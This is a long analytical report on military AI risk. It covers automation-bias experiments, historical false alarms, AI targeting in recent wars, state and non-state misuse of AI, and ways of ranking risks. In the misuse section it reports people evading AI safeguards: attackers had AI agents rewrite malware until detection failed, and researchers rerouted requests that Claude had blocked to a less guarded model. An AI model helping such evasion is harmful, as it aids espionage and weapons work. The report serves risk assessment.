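Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds they did ten real ones, with seven or ten seconds for each picture and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

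Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. Because the advice was random, it must have contradicted them in about half of the rounds. If they almost never changed an answer that the advice supported, they gave way to

0.23 ÷ 0.5 = 0.46

or 46 percent of the contradictions.

The researchers also scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with almost no background relied on the AI relatively little. Reliance peaked near the average score of about 0.22, then fell and levelled off above about 0.31. Horowitz and Kahn think people with a little experience feel they understand AI but don't yet know its limits. If so, an army might be most at risk of relying too much on AI just after putting its staff through a short introductory course.

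The curve is fairly weak evidence for that, however. Background in AI explained only a small part of the differences between people, and only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. Changing an answer to follow a well-tested adviser may also have been sensible rather than a sign of too much trust, since the average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing. Horowitz's theory of hype and trust is about how the same users change as they gain experience, but the survey compared different people at one time.

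### Cadets at West Point and soldiers in Israel

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the survey group did so in 9.0 percent. These percentages are shares of all trials with AI advice, including the roughly half in which the advice was right. For only the trials with wrong advice, the team used a statistical model to estimate rates of about 8 percent for the cadets and 18 percent for the survey group.

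The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested (8.5 percent of the time, against 4.6 percent). It hardly mattered to them whether the adviser was an AI or a human. This is roughly how an army would want its officers to behave. Training may be the reason, but the cadets were also better at the task, and people who can see the right answer need advice less. They identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, against 52 percent for the public. The gap between the cadets and the public in how they responded to advice remained when the team adjusted for practice scores.

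Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. The 45 percent is probably too high, because the team counted a rejection whenever the advice was correct and the person didn't change their answer. The cadets received AI advice in about 520 of the easier trials, and their percentages are out of 516, so the count seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with a cadet who was already right.

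In a larger experiment, Shereshevsky and two colleagues built a replica of a real targeting system and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the study's abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) reports that they were less ready to approve a strike if a decision-support system had provided the intelligence than if human officers had, above all when the expected collateral damage was high. The difference disappeared when the researchers supplied more detail about the intelligence.

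Shereshevsky found no evidence of automation bias and warns that scholars have repeated the idea so often that it could become conventional wisdom without proof. The warning is fair, but the experiment compared trust in machines with trust in people, and soldiers may trust both too much. Suppose 50 of every 100 recommended strikes are bad, and soldiers reject 20 of the bad ones when a human recommends them and 30 when a machine does. They are more sceptical of the machine, but they still approve 20 of its bad strikes. More detailed recommendations could make this worse if the program gives convincing reasons for a wrong identification.

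### When people cannot check for themselves

Other experiments have found much more reliance, or none at all. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people took part in simulated drone strikes. In each trial, they saw eight photographs for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall the symbol. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their answer 58.3 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent.

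If they had been equally likely to reverse right and wrong answers, their accuracy would have fallen further, to about 46 percent, so they could still tell to some extent when they had been right. But they lost most of their advantage over chance by deferring to a machine that answered at random.

Australian trainee officers, by contrast, made about the same decisions whether the labels on film clips were right, wrong or missing. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainees clips of a stranger approaching a friendly soldier, and asked them to shoot or hold fire. The labels resembled those that image-recognition software produces. The trainees could look for a rifle or a camera themselves, and the researchers had warned them that the labels might be wrong. With only 81 trainees, the study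 could easily have missed a small effect.

These results suggest that people rely on a machine most when their own evidence is weakest, so it matters what the neighbour's command post shows its officers. An officer who sees the satellite photograph can notice that the "launcher" is a timber truck, but one who sees only a red dot on a map has nothing to compare with the program's report. Officers in missile warning are usually in the second position.

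Machine advice can also influence moral choices. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues had 62 American military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then choose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 cadets changed their choice: 49 percent of those with a robot adviser and 48 percent of those with a human one. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 changed again. No group answered a second time without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway.

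Three months is unusually long for such research. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, which is too short to show how an officer behaves after seeing a program succeed every day for months. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera in which people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Improving a program can therefore let more mistakes through. Suppose the neighbour's program makes 10 mistakes in every 100 reports and a watchful officer catches 8, so 2 get through. An update cuts the mistakes to 4, but the officer relaxes and catches only 1, so 3 get through.

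### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty in a bunker near Moscow, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Petrov reported a false alarm, and he was right. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the satellite's sensors.

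In later interviews, Petrov explained that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, that he knew the system was new and did not fully trust it, and that ground radars had detected nothing. He also admitted that he had been far from certain. All of his reasons came from outside the alarm, so an officer who knew only the computer's reliability rating would have had no grounds for doubt.

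Nobody can know whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war, as many accounts claim. He could not launch anything, and his superiors might have waited for the radars too. But they would have received his report only weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, when relations with Washington were very bad. Petrov showed that an officer can overrule a machine under extreme pressure, but one case is little evidence of how often others would.

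### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American soldiers trusted a machine when they should have doubted it. Batteries of the Patriot, an air-defence system that tracks missiles and aircraft and can fire without a human command, shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three crew members. The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a battery mistook it for a missile that homes in on radars, according to a British defence ministry summary quoted by The Register (2004).

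The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found three main shortcomings. The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft performed very badly, as it had in many exercises. Batteries had poor links to other units, so a crew could be "very much alone". The Army had set up the Patriot for heavy missile attacks, with a largely automatic procedure and operators who had learned to trust the software. In the 30-day campaign, however, the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

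The Patriot's error rate in that campaign depends on what one counts. It shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,500. But Breaking Defense counted only 11 Patriot launches, so

2 ÷ 11 ≈ 0.18

or 18 percent of them hit friends. A pilot deciding whether to fly would want to know the first rate. An operator deciding whether to fire needs something closer to the second. The neighbour's generals could likewise hear that their program is wrong about one vehicle in 20,000 and not realise that a fifth of its alarms are false.

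*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) explains that in some of the Patriot incidents the system was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic firing the default, training relied on rote drills, and crews remembered the Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for 35 years, concluded that with a poorly trained crew such a system becomes "a de facto fully automated system". Rivals therefore learn little from a government's promise to keep a human in the loop unless they also know how it trains that human.

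Teaching crews to be suspicious is not enough either. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare the Patriot with Aegis, a similar system that the US Navy runs with more people and more emphasis on human judgement. In 1988, while fighting Iranian boats, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The crew had reported a military aircraft descending, although Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing.

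### What carries over to machine learning

Neither the Soviet satellites of 1983 nor the Patriots of 2003 used modern machine learning. Engineers had written the rules these systems followed and could check afterwards which rule had failed. A program that learns from examples is harder to examine, and its mistakes often look plausible. Petrov knew roughly how his system worked and where it might be weak, but an officer using a language model that changes every few months may not know this about the model.

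The causes that lay outside the software carry over best. The Army used a system designed for one kind of war in another, left its crews short of other information, and trained them to trust the software. The neighbour could make all of these mistakes with a program that learns. For example, it might train its launcher-finder on wartime exercises and then rely on it in a peacetime crisis, when nearly every vehicle it detects is harmless.

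Outsiders can see some of this. The 2002 guidance on the Patriot's default mode was an official document, and the poor results in exercises preceded the deaths. If the ministry obtained the neighbour's manual, it could check the default setting, the time allowed for each decision, and whether the officer must consult a second source before passing on a report.

### AI in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

By late 2026, armed forces had used AI to support decisions in several wars. Many of the claims about these wars come from anonymous officers or from one of the parties, so analysts need to separate the documented uses from the disputed ones.

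| War | Documented | Alleged or unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ukraine | Ukraine's Delta, Kropyva and GisArta systems combine battlefield data and recommend actions | How often drones that guide themselves hit the wrong thing |
| Gaza | Israel used Gospel and Lavender to help select targets | How often Lavender was wrong and how carefully officers checked it |
| Iran, 2026 | American forces used Maven to speed up targeting | Whether software contributed to a deadly strike on a school |

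The war in Ukraine is the best source of evidence on autonomous drones. Both sides have used drones that can stay on a target by image recognition after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. In most reported cases, a person chooses the target first. Neither side appears to have published how often the software then locks on to something else. The incentives are also unusual, because a pilot who would otherwise lose the drone to jamming risks little by letting the software finish the flight.

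Reports on Gaza give more figures, but they are also more disputed. The NZ Herald reports that Lavender, an AI system, uses a percentage score to predict how likely a person is to belong to a militant group. In 2024 journalists citing Israeli intelligence officers reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, that it was wrong in about 10 percent of cases, and that officers sometimes spent only 20 seconds on each name. If the first two figures were right, up to about 3,700 people would have been marked by mistake. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described its systems as tools that help analysts.

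Outside experts disagree as well. A specialist with American defence contracts said in The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) that the Israelis "really weren't putting humans in the loop" to check targets. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* doubts that Israel's target-generating system was as sophisticated and autonomous as reports claimed. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post investigation, think that the reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong, and that the strikes reflected how much uncertainty commanders were willing to accept. If so, the blame would shift from the officer at the screen to the people who set that threshold.

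According to the NZ Herald, several officers had long worried that the machine-learning technology had deeper, hidden flaws, and reports to senior Israeli leaders didn't indicate whether intelligence came from human analysts or from machines. A general who doesn't know that a program was involved can't be suitably sceptical of it. None of the experiments would have caught this problem, because participants always knew who or what was advising them.

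In the war with Iran, the pace of American strikes is much better documented than the checking behind them. The Washington Post reported 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, a figure that Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) repeats. That is one target every 86 seconds, but officers could have spent longer on each, because planners could have prepared many of the targets weeks earlier and many officers can work at once. According to Kahn and colleagues, one American corps had used Maven before the war to match, with only 20 people, the performance of a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000. If 20 people had divided the 1,000 targets among themselves and worked around the clock, they would have had about 29 minutes for each.

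Critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI targeting could outpace human checking (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The best-known case is the strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab. A Ukrainian drone developer thought it exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). The developer knows such weapons well but was judging the strike as an outsider, and this interpretation did not establish whether software had picked the school.

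Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined American use of AI in Somalia before these wars and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians, which had increased. That counts against the claim that AI automatically makes strikes more precise. It is weaker evidence that AI caused the increase, because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Project Maven began.

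### More targets and wider wars

Even with perfect checking, AI could let an army destroy far more without breaking any law, and Shereshevsky considers this the more serious danger. The laws of war allow an army to attack enemy forces but do not require it to attack all of them, and armies have often held back partly because they could not find more targets. In his illustration, human analysts might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 a day, which is 18,250 a year. Shereshevsky presents this as theory and concedes that armies in a bitter war might have bombed as heavily without AI.

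The campaign against Iran partly fits the theory. American and Israeli forces struck 13,000 targets in the first month, but nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Former officials also told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as designed. If so, the main failure was leaders' mistaken belief about what faster targeting could achieve, which a rival's leaders could also hold before starting a war.

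The first day's strikes also killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A nuclear-armed government could take this as evidence that its own leaders might not survive the first day of a conventional war. That fear underlies the arguments for launching early or delegating authority. It is unclear how much AI contributed, since states killed enemy leaders long before they had Maven. These accounts include no escalation traced to a machine's mistake. That is mildly reassuring, though investigators might need years and secret records to find such a case.

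### What stays secret and what real commands can teach

The public record is a poor sample of what happens when officers use these systems. The full Defense Science Board report on the Patriot remains secret, and outsiders learned of Petrov's false alarm only in the 1990s. Errors that kill people are more likely to become public because deaths are hard to hide, while an officer who quietly dismisses a bad report leaves no evidence for journalists to find.

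This secrecy can mislead in either direction. Suppose a warning program makes 100 serious mistakes in ten years. Officers catch 97, and the other three lead to publicly known shootings. Someone who knows only about the shootings could conclude that officers never catch mistakes. They could also conclude from three shootings in ten years that mistakes are rare, although the program depends on an officer catching one almost every month.

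The opponents are also unrepresentative. Neither Hamas nor Iran had nuclear weapons, so an American or Israeli officer who approved a bad target was not risking a nuclear reply. That might have made officers quicker to approve strikes than they would be against a nuclear power. But officers in a nuclear crisis also have less time and more fear, which could make them hasty for different reasons. The war in Ukraine is a closer match, since Russia has nuclear weapons and both armies work hard to deceive each other's sensors. Even there, neither side's AI is known to have threatened the other's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

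These are good reasons not to calculate the probability of a nuclear accident from Gaza or Iran, but the wars are still useful evidence because no experiment can reproduce their conditions. A volunteer in a survey is not exhausted, has no commander demanding more targets, and will not have to live with having killed someone. The Patriot's defaults and the unlabelled Israeli reports came to light because organisations were using real systems under pressure. Such evidence can establish that a pathway exists and show where it begins, even when it can't show how often officers will follow it to the end.

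The ministry can fill part of the gap by testing its own staff. Airports test luggage screeners by inserting fake images of weapons during ordinary shifts, and the ministry could insert false reports into its officers' routine work for several months, with safeguards to stop anyone from acting on them. It would learn how often tired officers catch a mistake, and whether they catch fewer as the program improves. The results would describe the ministry's officers better than the neighbour's. Of the experiments described here, only Horowitz and Kahn's included people from China or Russia, and those were civilians from cities looking at pictures of aircraft.

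## Evidence on misuse and on the spread of military AI to other groups

Misuse is deliberate, unlike an officer's mistake in believing a false report. Risk lists tend to group three different things under "misuse", and the evidence for each comes from different sources.

| Kind of misuse | Who does the harm | Example with the program that finds launchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State misuse | The neighbour's own agencies, through coercion, repression or deception | Its secret police use the program to follow opposition politicians' cars |
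| Deliberate transfer | A partner government or militia that the neighbour equips | A militia uses it to ambush the ministry's convoys |
| Uncontrolled spread | Criminals or armed groups that steal, buy or download the tool | Smugglers use it to find gaps in border patrols |

A list of risks from the neighbour's military AI should cover the militia and the smugglers because the neighbour's decisions affect what AI those groups can get. Its government chooses which partners to equip, how well to guard its software, and whether its companies may publish powerful models with weak safeguards. The neighbour can also do harm through a militia and deny responsibility.

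The ministry could also blame the wrong party. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) warns that a sophisticated cyberattack is no longer a reliable sign of a state. Suppose the neighbour breaks into the ministry's networks 20 times a year and criminals manage two break-ins of the same quality. Blaming the neighbour is then right 91 percent of the time. If AI lets the criminals manage 60, the figure drops to

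20 ÷ (20 + 60) = 0.25

or 25 percent. A minister who keeps retaliating out of habit would mostly be punishing the neighbour for other people's crimes.

Armed groups get much of their technology from shops and from companies in third countries. An entry on spread should therefore specify what the rival contributed, so that analysts don't blame it for misuse it had no part in.

### Russian spies and an American model

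The best-documented recent case of state misuse is a Russian espionage campaign that Anthropic found on its own platform. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) reports that the activity matched that of a group Western agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies and defence companies.

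According to Anthropic, the attackers used AI at every stage, from choosing whom to deceive to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security software detected one of their tools, AI agents rewrote it until it was no longer detected. The human operators mostly stepped in to refine the instructions. The attackers also stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system, so the campaign was both a misuse of AI and a theft of military technology.

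It is harder to tell how much the AI added. Anthropic judges that a campaign like this would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, but Russian intelligence had employed such people long before it used Claude. The company qualifies its boldest claim, that attackers can now change their tools faster than defenders can detect them, with "at least in theory". Outside evidence supports part of the account, since Microsoft had described the group's use of hotel Wi-Fi in July 2026.

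Other cases involved repression and deception. Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes a China-linked operation that searched more than 100 WhatsApp groups for Uyghurs in Syria whom it could pressure or pay to inform on armed Uyghur groups. The operator used Claude to translate the conversations and get advice on exploiting money problems and relatives still in Xinjiang. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Russian state media used Claude to write propaganda disguised as independent reporting, including fabricated claims about an election in Moldova.

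These cases show that state-linked groups use AI in this way, but not how often. Martin notes that Anthropic gave no figures for the overall scale of misuse, and the company says it chose notable cases rather than typical ones. Anthropic could also see only misuse on its own platform. A secret police force that runs a downloaded model on its own computers leaves the company no record, so the published cases probably overstate the share of misuse that involves American models.

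### What states pass to their partners

States have long armed proxies, and they now send them drones through the same channels. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* describes a network in which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea trade battlefield lessons and parts. Russia has used Iranian drone designs in Ukraine, and lessons from that use have shaped weapons that Iran later gave to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon.

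Such help doesn't always matter much. Ukraine reportedly sent about 150 drones and 20 experienced operators to the Syrian rebel group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, but according to the same reporting, they played only a modest role. The rebels had been making their own drones since 2019.

When Kempkey and her two co-authors wrote the paper in August 2026, they had not yet seen advanced AI spread in these ways. A month later, Anthropic disclosed that a weapons team in northern Yemen had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Several copies of the model wrote code, did research and checked each other's work. The New York Times concluded from the context that the team belonged to the Iran-backed Houthis.

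Iran apparently didn't have to supply the AI, because the team could use a commercial product from an American company. A patron may therefore matter less for software than for rocket motors and explosives, which can't be downloaded. The team still had to build and fly the weapon. Basu reports that one guided-rocket test apparently failed and that within hours the engineers asked Claude why. That suggests AI shortened their work, but diagnosing a failure quickly doesn't mean they could build a reliable missile.

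### Cartel drones in Mexico

The clearest figures on how fast a military technique can spread come from Mexican drug cartels. CSIS's *Illicit Innovation* gives counts of drone attacks from Mexico's defence ministry:

| Period | Drone attacks |
| --- | --- |
| 2020 | 5 |
| 2021 | 107 |
| 2022 | 233 |
| First half of 2023 | 260 |

Attacks rose about 21-fold in the first year and then roughly doubled each year, if the second half of 2023 was like the first. Some of the early rise may reflect soldiers learning to recognise and record such attacks. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* cites the same CSIS counts, so it is not independent evidence of the rise.

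Human skill spread in Mexico, and AI had little to do with it. The cartels typically bought ordinary commercial drones, attached explosives, and had a person steer them over the target. Cartel members later reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn more advanced flying, but the counts end two years before that report. War on the Rocks, an American defence website, adds that Latin American criminals also invent their own tactics. The figures are therefore good evidence that armed groups adopt cheap weapons quickly, but much weaker evidence that they will adopt military AI as quickly.

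The harm grew more slowly than the number of attacks. CSIS found that drones killed far fewer people in Mexico and Colombia than firearms did. Their main effect was fear, and in 2023 about 600 people reportedly fled one Mexican town amid constant attacks. The groups had no factories, so they depended on drones that others made and sold. Governments could try to cut off that supply, but they can't do the same with software that anyone can copy.

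### Novices in a laboratory

Many lists include the danger that AI could help a small group make a biological weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on that question. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from three American companies, with some of the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

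Four people with AI completed the core set of tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five without it (6.6 percent), a difference that was not significant. People with AI got somewhat further through the intermediate steps, and the team estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

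The trial's results make a very large benefit from AI unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate one. Its designers had expected 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. So few people finished in either group that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. Experts and superforecasters had also expected many more people to finish and AI to provide a clear benefit.

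AI helped novices much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that number appears to be an odds ratio, and accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.5.

Models have changed since the laboratory trial. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI. On one task, the original analysis implied that 56 people in the AI group had chosen the right materials and only 12 had succeeded, which suggested that clumsy hands were the main problem. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked. Among them, the success rate was

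12 ÷ 29 ≈ 0.41

or 41 percent, about twice what the earlier figures implied. The models had often given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions, so a new trial might find a larger benefit.

That is still a prediction, because better advice doesn't guarantee better laboratory work. A trial in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does little to settle whether the prediction is right. Novices had five hours to write a plan with one of two recent models, and none of them entered a laboratory. The company concluded that neither model gave material help, but acknowledged that the sample was small and the results were not statistically significant.

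Some specialists think that inexperience never offered much protection. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on inexperience as a safeguard. On the other hand, Hong's participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and nobody was trying to stop them. A real group would have to obtain the laboratory and materials in secret.

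The trial also reveals little about the neighbour's military scientists, who are not novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with some university training may benefit more from AI because they ask better questions and can recognise a bad answer. Basu reports a case of this kind, in which researchers with a state-backed grant sought help making a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous, work intended for a military institute. Claude blocked the most sensitive requests, and the researchers' platform sent those requests to a rival model with weaker safeguards. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026) puts states and non-state groups in one research agenda. A risk list should probably give them separate entries, since a state already has the laboratories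 and staff that a small group lacks.

### False information in a crisis

A fabricated video or message could make leaders think that an attack is coming, hide who carried out a real one, or use up the hours they have for checking. Suppose the minister thinks there is a 2 percent chance that the neighbour is about to attack. A leaked video then appears in which the neighbour's general gives the order. When such videos were hard to forge, one might have been 50 times as likely to appear before a real attack as at any other time. The chance of an attack would then be

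(0.02 × 50) ÷ (0.02 × 50 + 0.98) ≈ 0.51

or 51 percent. If AI makes forgery so easy that the video is only five times as likely before a real attack, the chance is about 9 percent. A minister who hasn't noticed the change will be far too alarmed. One who has learned to distrust every video may ignore a real warning.

The minister may never see the video. If the ministry used software to predict political tension from social media, as some Chinese units want to do, it could reduce thousands of forged posts to one line in the minister's summary, "hostility rising", with nothing to show where that line came from.

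There is much more evidence that AI-made deception could affect a military crisis than that it has. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* cites research linking false information on social media to polarisation and domestic terrorism, and a finding that 75 percent of UN peacekeepers say disinformation affects their safety. That finding covers all disinformation, including rumours made without AI. The paper also cites a 2023 Brookings study by Daniel Byman and colleagues on how deepfakes could manufacture provocations between states. Kempkey and her co-authors add their own hypothesis that the same damage extends to crisis communication between great powers. The fabricated claims about Moldova are a real case of AI-made political deception, but they targeted an election. None of this establishes that a forgery has changed a leader's decision in a military crisis.

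Unlike voters, leaders can also telephone the other government, ask their own intelligence services, or wait for a satellite to pass over the general's bases. Some companies are adopting digital labels that record where an image came from. These checks take time, so a forgery is most dangerous when leaders believe they have only minutes to respond.

### How certain the spread is and how much harm follows

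Some analysts regard the spread of military AI to other groups as its most certain risk. Nobody can take back a model once people have downloaded it, and cheap drones are already on sale. In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, Bego (2026) expects more countries to develop military AI. She thinks a fall in AI companies' valuations could push developers towards cheaper open models, although she calls her projections speculative.

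Tests of models that anyone can download partly support this view. In Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), researchers asked models to work out where people lived from a week of their posts. The typical error was 26 kilometres for Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, and 20 kilometres for the best Claude model. Open models were much further behind on weapons. When models wrote software to guide a simulated drone into a parked, brightly coloured vehicle, the best Claude model's drones hit it on 80 percent of launches and Kimi K3's on 15 percent. No model could reliably hit a camouflaged or evading vehicle.

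Other analysts emphasise that a group with downloaded AI still needs materials, money, people who can keep a secret, and a reason to attack. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* points out that decades of freely available bomb-making manuals did not produce a surge of sophisticated attacks. Several attackers and plotters used AI for planning in 2025, but there is little evidence that it made their attacks more effective. Groups that depend on local people for recruits and shelter also have reason to avoid indiscriminate killing. Anthropic accepts that materials and manufacturing equipment will remain an important constraint on weapons for now.

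The two positions are mostly compatible, because one is about who will have the tools and the other is about what they can do with them. For hacking, surveillance and propaganda, software is most of what a group needs, so spread leads to harm quickly. Armed drones also require hardware and pilots, and the cartels found both within a few years. The barriers still look highest for biological weapons, but the main evidence comes from models that were over a year old by late 2026. A single failure of those barriers could kill a great many people.

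The ministry could examine the drones it shoots down to check whether AI itself has begun to spread. If a militia's drone needs a pilot all the way to the target, it shows only that the militia can fly drones. If the wreck contains software that recognises vehicles, the ministry's engineers can compare it with public models and with any software they have recovered from the neighbour's drones. That might reveal whether the neighbour supplied the software or the militia downloaded it.

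## Ranking and revising risks without reliable probabilities

A ministry that has gathered all this evidence will have more risks on its list than it can deal with. It has to decide which to address first, although its experts don't trust their own probabilities. One way is to break each risk into steps, estimate the probability of each step and multiply the estimates. Another is to set the probabilities aside and look for a plan that would have tolerable results whatever the rival does.

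### Multiplying along a pathway

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang took the multiplying approach in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, published in August 2026. They wanted to know whether smaller wars, such as civil wars and proxy wars, could lead to war between great powers as AI improves. Their model of direct escalation has four factors:

risk = conflict rate × great-power involvement × escalation × (1 − de-escalation)

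The model multiplies the rate of smaller conflicts by the share in which great powers back opposite sides, the share of those in which pressure to escalate builds up, and the share of those in which nobody relieves the pressure. The paper labels the result a probability of great-power war given a smaller conflict. Since the first factor is a rate, the result is easier to read as the expected number of great-power wars a year.

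Kempkey and colleagues put no numbers into the formula, so the ones here are invented. Suppose five smaller wars start each year, great powers back opposite sides in 20 percent of them, 10 percent of those escalate dangerously, and diplomacy fails in 5 percent of the dangerous cases. Then

5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005

or one great-power war every 200 years. Now suppose that each factor could really be three times lower or three times higher, so that its highest value is nine times its lowest. The product is then uncertain by a factor of

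9 × 9 × 9 × 9 = 6,561

and the answer lies anywhere between one war in 16,200 years and one every two and a half years. A minister could ignore the first risk and would have to drop everything else for the second.

That range assumes that all four estimates are wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel. In that case, if each ninefold range covers 90 percent of the plausible values, the matching range for the product is roughly 81-fold, from one war in 1,800 years to one in 22. But the errors may well be related. Software that speeds up a proxy war could raise two factors together, by making escalation more likely and leaving diplomats less time. Kempkey and colleagues also describe a link in the other direction, in which a deeply involved great power may try harder to hide its role, and the secrecy makes escalation less likely.

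The formula is more useful for comparing measures than for estimating the total risk. Halving any one factor halves the product, whatever the other three are, so the ministry doesn't need to know how large the risk is to ask which factor it could halve most easily. The last factor is easy to underrate. Raising diplomacy's success rate from 95 to 99 percent cuts the chance of failure from 5 percent to 1, which removes four-fifths of the risk.

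Kempkey and colleagues have a second formula for smaller wars that raise tension without escalating directly. It multiplies the rate of great-power crises by the share of crises that lead to war, and then by a multiplier for how much the smaller wars destabilise relations. A multiplier of 1 means no effect. If great powers have a crisis every five years and 2 percent of crises lead to war, the yearly risk is 0.4 percent, and a multiplier of 1.5 raises it to 0.6 percent. A government lowers the risk of direct escalation by managing a particular conflict, but it may need arms control or stronger alliances to lower this background risk.

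### What a record of zero can show

The Cold War is the main historical check on the first formula. None of its dozens of proxy wars led to a direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. According to the paper, the pressure was high but the superpowers managed it, sometimes only barely. American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. In a study of 58 cases in which great powers had committed to defending an ally, the adversary escalated anyway 41 percent of the time.

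This is plausible, but if officers dismissed more than a thousand false alarms without a disaster, the checks may have been better than "only just". The record is also too short to settle the matter. None of the 36 proxy wars escalated, but at the usual 95 percent confidence level, that is consistent with an escalation rate as high as 8 percent per war.

The count depends on how "great power" is defined. Chinese and American troops fought each other in Korea for nearly three years, so classifying China as a great power in 1950 raises the count from zero to one and the rate from zero to about 3 percent.

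### The probability yardstick

Kempkey and colleagues graded their factors mostly with terms from the probability yardstick, a scale British intelligence analysts use so that readers attach roughly the same probability to the same phrase.

| Phrase | Approximate probability |
| --- | --- |
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
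| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

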